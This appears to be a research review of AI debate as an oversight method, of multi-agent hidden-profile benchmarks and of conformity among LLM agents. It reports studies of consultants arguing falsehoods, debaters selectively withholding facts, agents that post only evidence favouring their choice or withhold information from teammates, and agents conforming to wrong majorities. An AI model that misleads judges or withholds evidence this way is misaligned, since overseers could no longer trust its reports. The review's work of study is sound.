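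Judges' prior beliefs still strongly influenced their verdicts. Among the 45 debate judges who started with the false general belief, accuracy on the specific statements rose from 20% to 44%. This gain was large but not statistically significant in so small a group, and more than half of these judges still chose the false statement after reading the case against it. Among judges who started with the correct general belief, accuracy rose from 62% to 70%.

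Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy and from 58 to 68 after debate. People who were more confident after a debate were more likely to be right. Among those who answered about the same statement whose debate they had judged, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who gave a confidence of at least 75.

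### AI judges with and without an assigned belief

Carro and colleagues also had weaker AI models judge the debates. With no assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was just short of statistical significance, and it also fell after consultancy. Three other commercial models hardly changed. All three small open models became less accurate, and the smallest, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

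Most of the commercial models probably had the facts already, so debate could add little. To create judges that started out wrong, the researchers instructed models to hold a false general belief. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% and GPT-4o's from 17.7% to 26.8%, but GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. These figures are hard to interpret as changes of mind. The researchers told each judge both to answer from the perspective of its assigned belief and to revise its judgment if the arguments were strong enough, so a model that stayed wrong may simply have prioritized the first instruction.

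For the small open models, the order of the arguments sometimes mattered more than their content. Without an assigned belief, Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly in 83.3% of debates when the argument for the true statement came first, and in 42.4% when the same arguments came in the opposite order. The same reversal lowered Gemma-3-4B's accuracy from 67.7% to 27.3%.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to overturn a belief. This would explain why their AI judges gained less than the judges in Khan and colleagues' study, who could not have known the hidden passage and started near chance. Human judges in the new experiments gained more than most of the models, perhaps because they knew less about the topics.

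### Juries

More judges might help if their errors differ. Carro and colleagues took 216 people who had already judged debates, put them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and combined each group's answers. The majority answer was right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised accuracy to 45.8% before and 65.3% afterwards, the best result for human judges. Group members did not influence one another's votes.

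When people discussed the debate with other judges in a chat room, they became more confident but not more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and 62.2% after the discussion, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

The AI panels consisted of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed some copies to hold the true general belief and others the false one, and one side always had one more judge than the other. In panels of three that had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during deliberation. Much of this drop may come from the scoring, since 4% of panels failed to agree and the researchers counted each failure as a wrong verdict.

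Copies in the minority often gave way even when they did not have to agree. In panels of three, 25.8% of those with the true belief abandoned the correct answer, while 17.7% of those with the false belief adopted it. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Correct minorities gave way more often than wrong ones, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

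The pattern reversed in panels of seven judges that used different models with different personas. Only 11.1% of minority judges with the true belief gave up the correct answer, and 27.8% of those with the false belief adopted it. Deliberation raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Carro and colleagues changed the models and the personas together, so it is unclear which change helped.

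Unlike members of a committee who each hold private facts, the judges on these panels had all read the same transcript, so a lone judge with the right answer had no new evidence to offer the others.

### Controversial claims

People hold firmer beliefs about COVID-19 than about fusion reactors. Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics as judges for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They judged claims such as "homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones", which a correct general belief does not settle. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant and could cite reference sources, and the judges could question them between rounds.

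Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debate sessions and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancy sessions. Most of the difference came from judges with mainstream views, whose final accuracy was 71.1% after debate and 55.9% after consultancy. Sceptics finished at 69.0% and 64.3%, a gap that could be due to chance. Each person judged several claims, so there were fewer than 896 judges.

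Both studies recorded the judges' answers before and after the debate, so we can calculate how often judges switched from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% |

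In both studies, debate corrected no more of the wrong answers than consultancy did. Its advantage came from protecting judges who were already right. A lone consultant arguing for a falsehood can talk judges out of a correct answer, and an opposing debater makes this much harder.

The opponent in a debate can also keep a judge from correcting a mistake, by giving the judge an argument for ignoring the decisive evidence. Among judges in the COVID-19 sessions who started out wrong, 75% changed to the right answer when a consultant argued for it, but only 45% did in debates, where someone also argued for the judge's original answer. This does not make consultancy the better choice, since nobody knows in advance whether the consultant is right.

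Confidence made mistakes harder to correct. In the COVID-19 debates, judges who began with a wrong answer corrected it 62% of the time when their initial confidence was low, but only 33% of the time when it was high. This fits the experiments on job candidates, although the claims that confident judges got wrong may also have been harder.

Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges than Carro and colleagues. Models with personas that imitated the human participants reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 69.8% for models without personas. The two studies used different questions and judge models, so the difference in results does not show that personas make AI judges more reliable in general.

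### Recording a first verdict

The human judges in both debate studies recorded a verdict before the arguments began. The researchers needed this first verdict to measure change, but they did not test whether recording it affected the outcome. Neither study had a group of judges who read the debate first and answered only once, like the 18 people who received all three lists together in the experiment by Faulmüller and colleagues. Such judges might have done better if recording an early verdict makes people defend it, or worse if it makes people read more carefully.

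One experiment by Carro and colleagues comes fairly close to testing whether recording an answer before a debate makes people less accurate after it. After the debate, 89 people answered a new question, about a different statement on the same technology. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as the 57.6% among people who answered the same question twice. This gives no sign that recording an answer first did harm, but the questions differed and everyone had already stated a general belief.

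The prompt for a single AI judge included its earlier answer next to the transcript, with an instruction to take that answer into account. Judges who voted as a panel did not see their earlier answers, but their prompts also differed in other ways, so comparing single judges with panels does not isolate the effect of seeing an earlier answer.

Neither study gave one debater a document that the other lacked. If a decisive fact from such a document contradicted the judge's belief, the judge would have reason to discount it, even if it were true, both because of that conflict and because the other debater could not confirm it.

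## AI agents that each hold different facts

Li and colleagues tested AI agents with HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles in which three or four copies of a model each hold the shared facts and one private fact. After discussion, the agents chose the right option 30.1% of the time, averaged over 15 models. A single agent given every fact chose it 80.7% of the time. The groups did much worse even though agents can reread their documents, which might be expected to give them an advantage over people.

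### An evacuation task

In one task, four agents play the leaders of a mountain village that must evacuate before heavy rain returns. They can go to West City over a bridge, to East Town through a tunnel, or to North Hill by a driveway or on foot. All four know that West City's hotels have supplies ready and that East Town offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school with little privacy, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails there. Each agent holds one more fact:

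- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The facts about the river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and those about the truck and the fire together rule out the tunnel. That leaves the driveway to North Hill. But an agent that knows about the dam and not the river has little reason to worry about the bridge, so it may not think the dam is worth mentioning.

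The agents also cannot solve this task by comparing opinions. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give a smaller example. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whichever type it has seen. The agents learn nothing from exchanging these estimates, but they can settle the question by telling each other the connector types. Chu and Shen measure the loss from sharing only probabilities as the prediction error that remains when every agent reports its probability perfectly, minus the error when everyone sees all the evidence. Here the loss is log 2 − 0, or one bit, which is the full uncertainty about whether the connectors match.

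They also tested a longer version with 60 combinations of orders and products. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer for 44, while a model that received the underlying specifications got all 60 right. In the village, an agent that only says it prefers West City likewise doesn't tell the others what it knows about the dam.

### Building and filtering the tasks

Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks by hand and adapted five from experiments on people. GPT-4.1 wrote the other 57. Its instructions required the shared facts to favour a wrong option even when combined with any one private fact. They also required that removing any one private fact would leave the answer uncertain.

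GPT-4.1 produced 200 candidate tasks, and GPT-4.1 agents attempted each one without discussion. The researchers kept a task if the agents were right at least 80% of the time when they had all the facts and at most 20% of the time when the facts were divided among them.

In the test, agents vote, discuss and vote again. Nobody tells them that their facts differ, and they are asked in the prompt to keep each message to one or two sentences. The score is the share of agents whose final vote is correct.

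Before discussion, the 15 models scored between 8% and 22%. Nearly all the tasks have three options, so random guessing would score about 33%. Discussion brought the average group from well below chance to roughly chance. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67%, compared with 98% when it had all the facts. GPT-5-Nano did not improve with discussion. Models that reasoned better alone did not reliably do better in groups.

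Li and colleagues also gave the three handwritten tasks to groups of four people, who chatted for 15 minutes and earned money for correct answers. Their accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. On the same tasks, GPT-4.1 agents went from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% for agents who had all the facts. Discussion closed about half of the gap for people and less than a third for the agents.

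### Changing the discussion

Most of the follow-up tests used GPT-4.1 on three tasks. Research on humans suggests that longer discussions bring out more private facts. Accuracy rose from 11% with 5 rounds of discussion to 23% with 15, but fell to 13% with 20. Li and colleagues suggest that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus, but with so few tasks, the drop may be due to chance.

Changing the agents' instructions helped only when the new instructions were about information.

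| Instruction | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|
| Standard | 23% |
| Cooperative | 20% |
| Very cooperative | 24% |
| Conflictual | 2% |
| Very conflictual | 26% |
| Think step by step | 22% |
| Told that members hold different information | 37% |
| Told to share all their information | 47% |

Under the "very conflictual" instruction, a quarter of individual votes were right, but no group reached a correct majority. Even agents told to share everything scored well below the 73% that GPT-4.1 reached when it had all the facts.

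Larger groups did worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. The decline was uneven, with groups of six doing better than groups of five. The researchers also tested each size above four on only five tasks, which they generated separately. Larger groups also have more private facts to bring out, since every member holds one that the answer depends on.

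Li and colleagues then instructed some of the four agents to dissent.

| Model | No dissenters | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 49% | 34% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 33% | 36% | 56% | 58% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 28% | 36% | 25% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 89% | 31% | 36% | 28% |

Adding a single dissenter doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's by 58 points. The dissenter's own vote can account for at most 25 of those points, so it must also have misled the other agents. A fifth model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, scored 67% without dissenters and did best with three, at 78%. Dissent seems to help groups that would otherwise agree too soon and to harm groups that were already finding the answer. The only way to tell in advance which kind of group a model will form is to test it on problems with known answers.

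### Disclosure or reasoning

Li and colleagues tested whether agents fail to disclose facts or fail to use them by automatically attaching everything an agent knew to its first message. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 4% to 93% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17% to 98%. When a separate agent summarised what the others had chosen to say, GPT-4.1 reached 24% and Gemini-2.5-Flash 71%. The researchers concluded that the agents can reason well enough over the facts but do not share them.

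This looks like the opposite of what human readers did, since most of them kept a wrong first choice even when a transcript gave them every fact. The procedure may partly explain the difference. Those readers knew which candidate they had already chosen, but the final voting prompt that Li and colleagues publish includes the discussion without the agent's own earlier vote, so the agents had less to defend. They were more like the people who saw every list of facts before choosing, most of whom chose correctly.

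The tasks also make reasoning look easy. The filter kept only tasks that GPT-4.1 could usually solve when given all the facts, so that model was almost certain to score well after full disclosure. In HiddenBench, the private facts tend to eliminate options, whereas people in the human experiments usually have to weigh many strengths and drawbacks.

AI readers do worse when they have to weigh facts. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 decision problems, such as choosing a supplier of hospital scanners. Each has five facts that favour the best option, three that favour a rival and four that are irrelevant. A scripted discussion mentions all twelve facts, and a separate model decides from the notes.

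When the useful facts were private and the misleading ones shared, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was right 73% of the time if each note listed the agents who had stated the fact, and 97% of the time without those names. The researchers had given the shared facts to every agent, so four names were no better evidence than one. The model treated four names as stronger evidence anyway, much as people trust a fact more when others confirm it. But when the shared facts were the useful ones, removing the names lowered the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, by 11 points.

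### Exchange, then decide

Li and colleagues also tried a short procedure that does not reveal who knows what. In each of two rounds, every agent states one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and what remains uncertain, and votes. On the same 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 rose from 4% to 80%, Gemini-2.5-Flash from 17% to 73% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite from 4% to 74%.

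The starting scores are strangely low compared with results on larger sets of tasks. GPT-4.1 scored 32% across the benchmark's 58 four-agent tasks, and the two Gemini models averaged 55% and 39% over the full set. Either the 18 tasks were unusually hard or something else about the baseline runs differed. The improvement is still substantial when measured against the scores on the larger sets, at about 48 points for GPT-4.1, 18 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 35 for Flash-Lite.

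The procedure also suits these tasks unusually well, because each agent holds only one private fact and can state two to four facts. An agent with 50 pages of documents would have to choose which facts to state, and might choose badly. The test also does not separate the effect of stating facts from the effect of criticising the leading option. *Consilience* (2026) describes a more elaborate way of controlling communication in hidden profiles.

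### Newer models on the same tasks

HiddenBench's main results come from 2025 models. In 2026, Imel and colleagues reran its discussions with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with reasoning mode off and only two rounds of messages. The group's majority was right 25% of the time, compared with 90% for the model when it had every fact. A search of the messages found only 1.7% of the private facts stated in full. The search matched exact wording, so it would miss paraphrases, but the discussions clearly contained little useful evidence. A separate reader did worse with the full transcript (26%) than with no notes (36%).

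With Llama-3.1-8B, an older model, asking agents to state their evidence before recommending anything raised the accuracy of a reader of the transcripts by 31 points. The same prompt had no detectable effect with Qwen2.5-7B, another older model.

A different set-up gave much better results. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on HiddenBench, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and found large gains from discussion. They told the agents that each held one piece of information the others had not seen. In every round, an agent could also share a private fact with the others by posting its label. In tests by Li and colleagues, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed had raised accuracy only from 23% to 37%, so the explicit option to post a fact probably accounts for much of the improvement.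 Neither of these retests included the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

Even with that opportunity, agents can be selective about what they share. In another task by Mansuri and colleagues, five agents choose between two job candidates, and the one with more positive findings is better. The shared briefing contains three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. An ordinary agent privately holds one more finding for the weaker candidate and two more for the stronger, so it prefers the weaker candidate, 4 to 3. If all five agents are in this position and pool everything, the stronger candidate wins 11 to 8. But if each posts only the finding that supports its choice, the visible count becomes 8 to 1 for the weaker candidate.

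Models that reason before answering tended to share in this way. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion, although it used the shared evidence less well. Giving agents a place to post facts may therefore be enough when each has only one fact, but not when they can choose which facts to post.

### Contracts, sums and mazes

Dividing information among agents lowers their success rate even when the facts they share don't point to a wrong answer. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took real legal, financial, medical and software documents and identified the smallest set of facts needed for each decision. Dividing those facts among agents lowered the success rate by an average of 22.9 percentage points across eight models, compared with giving them all to one model. When the agents had to find the facts in the source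 documents themselves, success fell by another 19.9 points.

Short messages caused part of the loss. On two sets of legal cases, raising the message limit from 32 to 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) lifted GPT-5.5's success rate from 55% to 79%, with no further gain at 256. HiddenBench's request for one or two sentences may have lowered its agents' success rate in a similar way.

Narrow questions also left some facts unreported. In some of the finance cases, one participant held most of the key facts and a coordinator questioned the participants in turn. The coordinator did not know which facts that participant held, so it often asked about only some of them. Concentrating the facts in one participant caused a loss 15.5 points larger with this questioning than when participants spoke without questions. Park and colleagues cut that difference to 5.9 points by adding the topics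 of the participant's facts to the question and asking for a report on each. A judge who questions a debater about documents only the debater has read faces the same problem as the coordinator.

Agents can also fail to share when they know exactly who needs what. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) gave ten agents different pieces of information and instructed them to maximise the group's total revenue. A public directory showed who held each piece, and sending one cost nothing. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as a simple program that always asked and always shared, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50% as many.

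When software answered every request automatically, o3 and o3-mini both scored above 90%. When software made the requests and the agents only had to answer, o3 scored 15% and o3-mini 17%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models withhold information, and a small bonus for sharing improved their results. But o3-mini answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game and did much worse when software made the requests, so some of its failure may come from having so many to handle. In either case, the agents cannot have failed just because they didn't know that others lacked a fact, which might explain failures on HiddenBench.

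In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite diagnosis from Li and colleagues. They split the input for each of 30 computing problems, such as sorting a list or finding a maximum, among 2 to 100 agents. The best of three open models, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded 37% of the time. On the simplest problems it scored 88% for partial correctness but 62% for complete success, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that agents gather information and then fail to combine it.

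The gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because complete success required every agent to submit the right answer. If nine of ten agents are correct, the group scores 90% on partial correctness but still fails, and the tenth agent may never have received the information. Still, once agents have the information, sorting a long list takes more work than ruling out a flooded bridge, so it would be unsurprising if the main difficulty shifted from sharing information to reasoning about it.

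Agents may also misunderstand facts that others do disclose. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) gave each agent in a pair a half-hidden copy of the same maze. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse in pairs than alone. In one failure, an agent gave positions as row and column, and its partner read them as column and row.

### A common goal and no outside judge

In all these experiments, the agents are supposed to want the same outcome, and the agents who discuss the evidence also vote. HiddenBench's conflictual prompts and dissenters change how agents argue, but no agent wins by getting the others to choose wrongly. In an oversight debate, the debaters compete and a separate judge decides, so the 30% figure is weak evidence of how often that judge would reach the right verdict.

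TeamGym comes closer on the second point, because in some versions a separate model reads the transcript and decides. That model was less accurate when the transcript included messages from participants who held none of the key facts. In 44 tax cases, Park and colleagues gave such participants long source documents. The model was right 21% of the time with the full transcript and 69% of the time after the researchers deleted those participants' messages, although both versions contained the key facts that others had communicated. These participants were trying to help, but a debater with a weak case would have a reason to produce such messages deliberately.

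Debaters also have reason to withhold private facts that hurt their case. Attaching each agent's facts to its first message, which worked so well on HiddenBench, would reveal these too, since it doesn't depend on the agent's willingness to share them. But whoever runs the debate can do this only if they have access to those facts.

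## How discussion among AI agents produces agreement

When AI agents discuss a question without an outside judge, the group has to turn several answers into one. In the usual method, which goes back to Du and colleagues, agents revise their answers after reading one another's, so from the second round on, each answer depends partly on what the others wrote. If three agents agree, they may have reached the same answer separately, or two may have copied the third.

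In nearly all the research on AI debate, every agent gets the same question and the same facts. These studies therefore measure how readily agents conform, and we can only infer from them what happens when one agent holds a fact the others lack.

### How a group settles on one answer

Du and colleagues found that the prompt's wording affected how easily agents gave way. One prompt asked for an updated response based on the other agents' opinions, while another told agents to treat those opinions as additional advice. The second made agents more stubborn, which led to longer discussions and better final answers. The researchers found the agents generally "agreeable" and suggested that training on human feedback might be the reason.

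Three copies of an early ChatGPT model answered 81.8% of arithmetic problems correctly after discussion, compared with 69.0% when they answered separately and voted. On school mathematics the figures were 85.0% and 81.0%, a gap that could be due to chance with only 100 problems. Sometimes every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still found the right one, which a vote on the first answers could not have done. Other groups agreed on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

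According to the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), about a fifth of later systems end the discussion only when the agents agree unanimously, while 13.4% have a judge evaluate the arguments. Many others take a vote.

Voting and requiring unanimity both favour the answer that already has more support. Suppose three agents split 2–1. If they must all agree, only one agent has to switch for the group to settle on the majority's answer, but two have to switch for it to settle on the minority's. In a vote, the lone agent loses unless it persuades at least one of the others. Either way, the group can reach a decision without learning why the lone agent disagreed.

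### Voting without the discussion

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked how much of the benefit comes from having several agents and how much from letting them talk. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven benchmarks on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The researchers compared a vote on the first answers with the results after two, three or five rounds of discussion.

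| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72% | 62% |
| Best form of discussion | 74% | 70% |
| Vote on the first answers | 77% | 72% |

For Qwen, the whole gap between voting and discussion comes from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the best form of discussion scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the two averaged 73.2% and 73.4%, respectively. For Llama, voting still scores more than 2 points higher when arithmetic is excluded.

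On arithmetic, Choi and colleagues found the opposite of what Du and colleagues found. The vote in Choi and colleagues' study may have done so much better because it had five voters instead of three, and each was more accurate alone (81% against 67%).

### Why counting answers does not help on average

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which each agent has an urn of balls, some representing the right answer and others representing wrong ones. To answer, the agent draws a ball at random and puts it back. It then looks at everyone's answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball to its urn for each one.

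In an example with three agents, each starts with an urn of two balls for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, so each has a 2/3 chance of answering correctly. After one round, each urn holds six balls.

| Right answers in the round | Chance of this happening | Agent's new chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8/27 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 12/27 | 4/6 |
| 1 | 6/27 | 3/6 |
| 0 | 1/27 | 2/6 |

The average of the last column, weighted by how likely each row is, is 2/3, exactly where the agent started. Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale: whatever has happened so far, its expected next value equals its current value. If *p*ₜ is an agent's chance of being right after round *t*, then

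E[*p*ₜ₊₁ | the agents' current beliefs] = *p*ₜ,

as long as the agents it listens to are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. Some groups drift towards the truth and others away from it, but discussion does not push them in either direction. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed almost flat from round to round.

A majority vote on the three agents' first answers is right in 20 of 27 cases, or 74%, compared with 67% for one agent.

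The model assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. An agent that knows a decisive fact adds one ball to each urn, just as a guessing agent does. The theorem therefore shows that discussion needs something to give right answers more influence than wrong ones, not that exchanging evidence is useless.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that agents' beliefs drift towards the right answer if they give confident answers more weight and the confident agents are more often right. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), training agents to criticise what they read produces a similar drift.

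Choi and colleagues tried to pull discussion toward the correct answer. When they froze an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, Qwen's accuracy after five rounds rose from 71% to 83%, but this requires knowing the right answer in advance. Rules that used the majority answer as a stand-in for the right one raised accuracy to about 76%, slightly below the plain vote.

### What happens to a divided group

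In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) studied groups of three copies of the same model. They tested three small open models on 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgment and safety. For comparison, the agents also answered each question repeatedly without seeing one another's responses, which the researchers call reflection.

Among groups that began with a 2–1 split and became unanimous within three rounds, 73–83% ended on the initial majority answer, depending on the model. Much of this would happen even if agents had no special tendency to follow majorities. If each agent copied a randomly chosen member of the group until they all agreed, the majority answer would win two-thirds of the time. The majority is also more likely to be right, so good arguments may explain some of the excess over two-thirds.

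The researchers let agents discuss 600 of the questions for twelve rounds. By the end, 94–99% of the groups that started out divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% under reflection.

This agreement made little difference to accuracy. After three rounds of discussion, the majority answer was right about one percentage point more often than the initial vote in two of the three models, and the gain in the third could be due to chance. But groups were unanimously wrong 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after discussion than after reflection.

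Batra and colleagues also estimated how many independent voters the three agents were worth. If ρ measures how strongly the agents tend to be right or wrong together, the number is

3 / (1 + 2ρ).

A group of three agents is worth three independent voters when their errors are independent (ρ = 0) and one when they always succeed or fail together (ρ = 1). After twelve rounds of discussion, initially divided groups were worth only 1.02–1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70–2.10 after reflection. Agreement among three agents after discussion therefore gives a user about one independent confirmation.

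AI agents may be more easily swayed by their peers than people are. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared human and AI groups on a card-selection task and found that AI agents' revisions followed their peers' answers more closely than people's did.

Stronger models are better at abandoning a wrong majority answer, but they still usually fail to do so. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave teams of agents logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. Agents that began a round in a correct majority ended it correct more than 97% of the time. When they began in a wrong majority, Gemini-2.5-Flash agents corrected themselves in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5-mini agents in 30.0%, compared with 3.6% for one team's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. These corrections were rare but more strongly associated with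 a correct final solution than any other change.

In the same study, discussion raised the share of four-person puzzles that teams solved from 17% to 69%, and the share of eight-person puzzles from 3% to 36%. The pre-discussion answers were decided by vote, so discussion did far better than voting. Some of the gain may come from extra reasoning, since the agents worked through the puzzle one person at a time during the discussion. Logic puzzles also suit discussion, because an agent can check another's argument against the rules.

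Not every group converges. In He, Chen and colleagues' *Minority Sentinel* (2026), three models from different companies discussed 1,754 questions for two rounds. Each had a different role, such as a cautious auditor who resists conformity. The agents remained split 2–1 on 39.1% of the questions. Following the majority is still the better choice in those cases, but it discards a correct answer from the lone agent 25.5% of the time.

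### Disagreement as a warning sign

Users can also tell from a split vote which answers to check. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from different providers judge whether programs were correct. The models first judged each program separately, then saw one another's verdicts and short excerpts of the reasoning in three further rounds.

After one round of discussion, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%. Accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.4% over all three rounds. Before the discussion, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and the vote was split on 16 of them. By the end, it was wrong about 22, all by unanimous vote.

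Shu then replaced one model's vote with the result of running some tests on the program. This could only change the outcome when the vote was 4–3. Before the discussion, it changed the outcome in 8 of 2,037 trials, all for the better, and afterwards it changed none. Those eight trials involved only two programs, so the check's benefit was small to begin with, and the loss of the warning signal is the more important result.

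These figures cover only 291 of the 600 programs, because Shu dropped a program whenever a model failed to give a readable verdict in any round. The dropped programs were much more likely to have closely split votes, so the results describe the easier cases.

### Changes that happen without other agents

The models might have become unanimous because they persuaded one another. Shu tested this by repeating the first round while giving each model less information from the others, using 280 programs that had readable verdicts in every condition.

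| What the models saw before judging again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| (First, separate verdicts) | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with generic reasons | 78.2% |
| Nothing from other models, only a request to look again | 83.6% |
| The others' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
| The others' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

Simply asking the models to look again produced about 80% of the increase. Seeing the other models' reasons as well as their verdicts added only 4.3 points over seeing the verdicts alone. The other models mostly affected which way a model changed its verdict. In the full discussion, 96.3% of changes went towards the majority the model had seen.

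This seems to conflict with the finding that most divided groups stayed divided under reflection, but the experiments differ in several ways. Shu's models chose between two verdicts, which makes agreement easier, while many of Batra and colleagues' questions had more options. The 36% figure also leaves out groups that agreed from the start. How much agreement a second look produces probably depends on the task, so researchers need to measure it for each task.

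In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five GPT-4o agents exam questions on which the agents disagreed and, as a control, asked each agent to reconsider its answer alone. The agents changed their answers 37% of the time. An experiment that counted every change as conformity would therefore greatly exaggerate the influence of other agents.

Apparent social pressure among AI agents may largely be a response to repeated text. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) showed six open models a repeated wrong answer without attributing it to any speaker. The models abandoned an initially correct answer 66.5% of the time, compared with 10.3% when the researchers just asked again. The practical problem for a group is the same either way, because an answer that several agents share appears several times in the transcript.

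Agents sometimes keep their positions throughout a discussion. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had newer models, including the GPT-5.6 family, discuss 50 political and social questions that have no right answer. Agents ended with the option they had first chosen in 92.2–96.6% of cases. They reported strong agreement in 71–96% of replies when told to be friendly, but in only 10–19% when told to be hostile. An agent's stated agreement is therefore a poor guide to whether it has changed its position.

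### What remains after an agent gives way

To test when an agent makes up its mind, Batra and colleagues interrupted it after it had read the others' messages but before it wrote any reasoning. Among agents that went on to change their answers, 49–65% already gave the new answer at that point, compared with 13–35% under reflection. The explanation an agent writes for changing its answer may therefore come after the decision.

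The content of the messages still matters. In two of the models, 60% and 69% of the other agents' influence came from their reasoning, and the rest came from their bare answers. A good argument or a new fact could therefore have an effect, but a bad argument can too.

An agent that adopts the majority answer may still keep some of the information behind its original one. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested this with questions that need an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. The intermediate step here is Spain, which nobody mentions. After the agent answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. Ni and Zou then examined the agent's internal activations with a method that estimates which words a model is ready to produce.

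In three of four models, agents that gave in still represented the original intermediate step. The researchers measured how often that step ranked among the 100 most likely words in the layers they examined, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated name. The difference was 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, 24 for Gemma-4-E4B, 22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's difference rose to 25 points when the agent could not see its earlier answer.

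Ni and Zou call this a represented premise, not a belief. The model can work out "Spain" from the question alone, so finding it does not prove that the agent secretly prefers Madrid. Agents that gave in also represented the step behind the peers' answer. Strengthening the original premise inside the network restored the original answer in the two Qwen models but not in Gemma. Still, the result suggests that an agent's final answer can fail to reflect the information available to it. If the same is true of private facts, an agent that goes along with the group might still be able to report its private fact when asked.

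### When following the others makes sense

Agents often improve their answers by switching to another agent's. Hao and colleagues studied agents that kept their answer when reconsidering alone but switched after seeing the others' answers. There were 349 switches from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. When at least one peer had the correct answer, helpful switches were more common than harmful ones (33% against 24%), after adjusting for how many peers supported the agent's original answer.

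Seeing the others' reasoning raised individual accuracy on the disputed questions from 42.2% under reflection to 45.9%, but it did not make the group more accurate. The majority vote across all 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions, and sharing the reasoning used 57% more tokens.

A lone correct agent also had little influence. In a separate test, the researchers chose which answers an agent saw from four peers. The agent answered correctly 5.6% of the time when no peer was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were.

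Sometimes an agent should follow the majority even against its own evidence. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) is unusual because it gives agents a private clue. In one task, a patient has either appendicitis or diverticulitis, with equal probability. The agent sees a symptom that points to the right illness two times in three, then learns the diagnoses of up to three colleagues, each of whom is also right two times in three.

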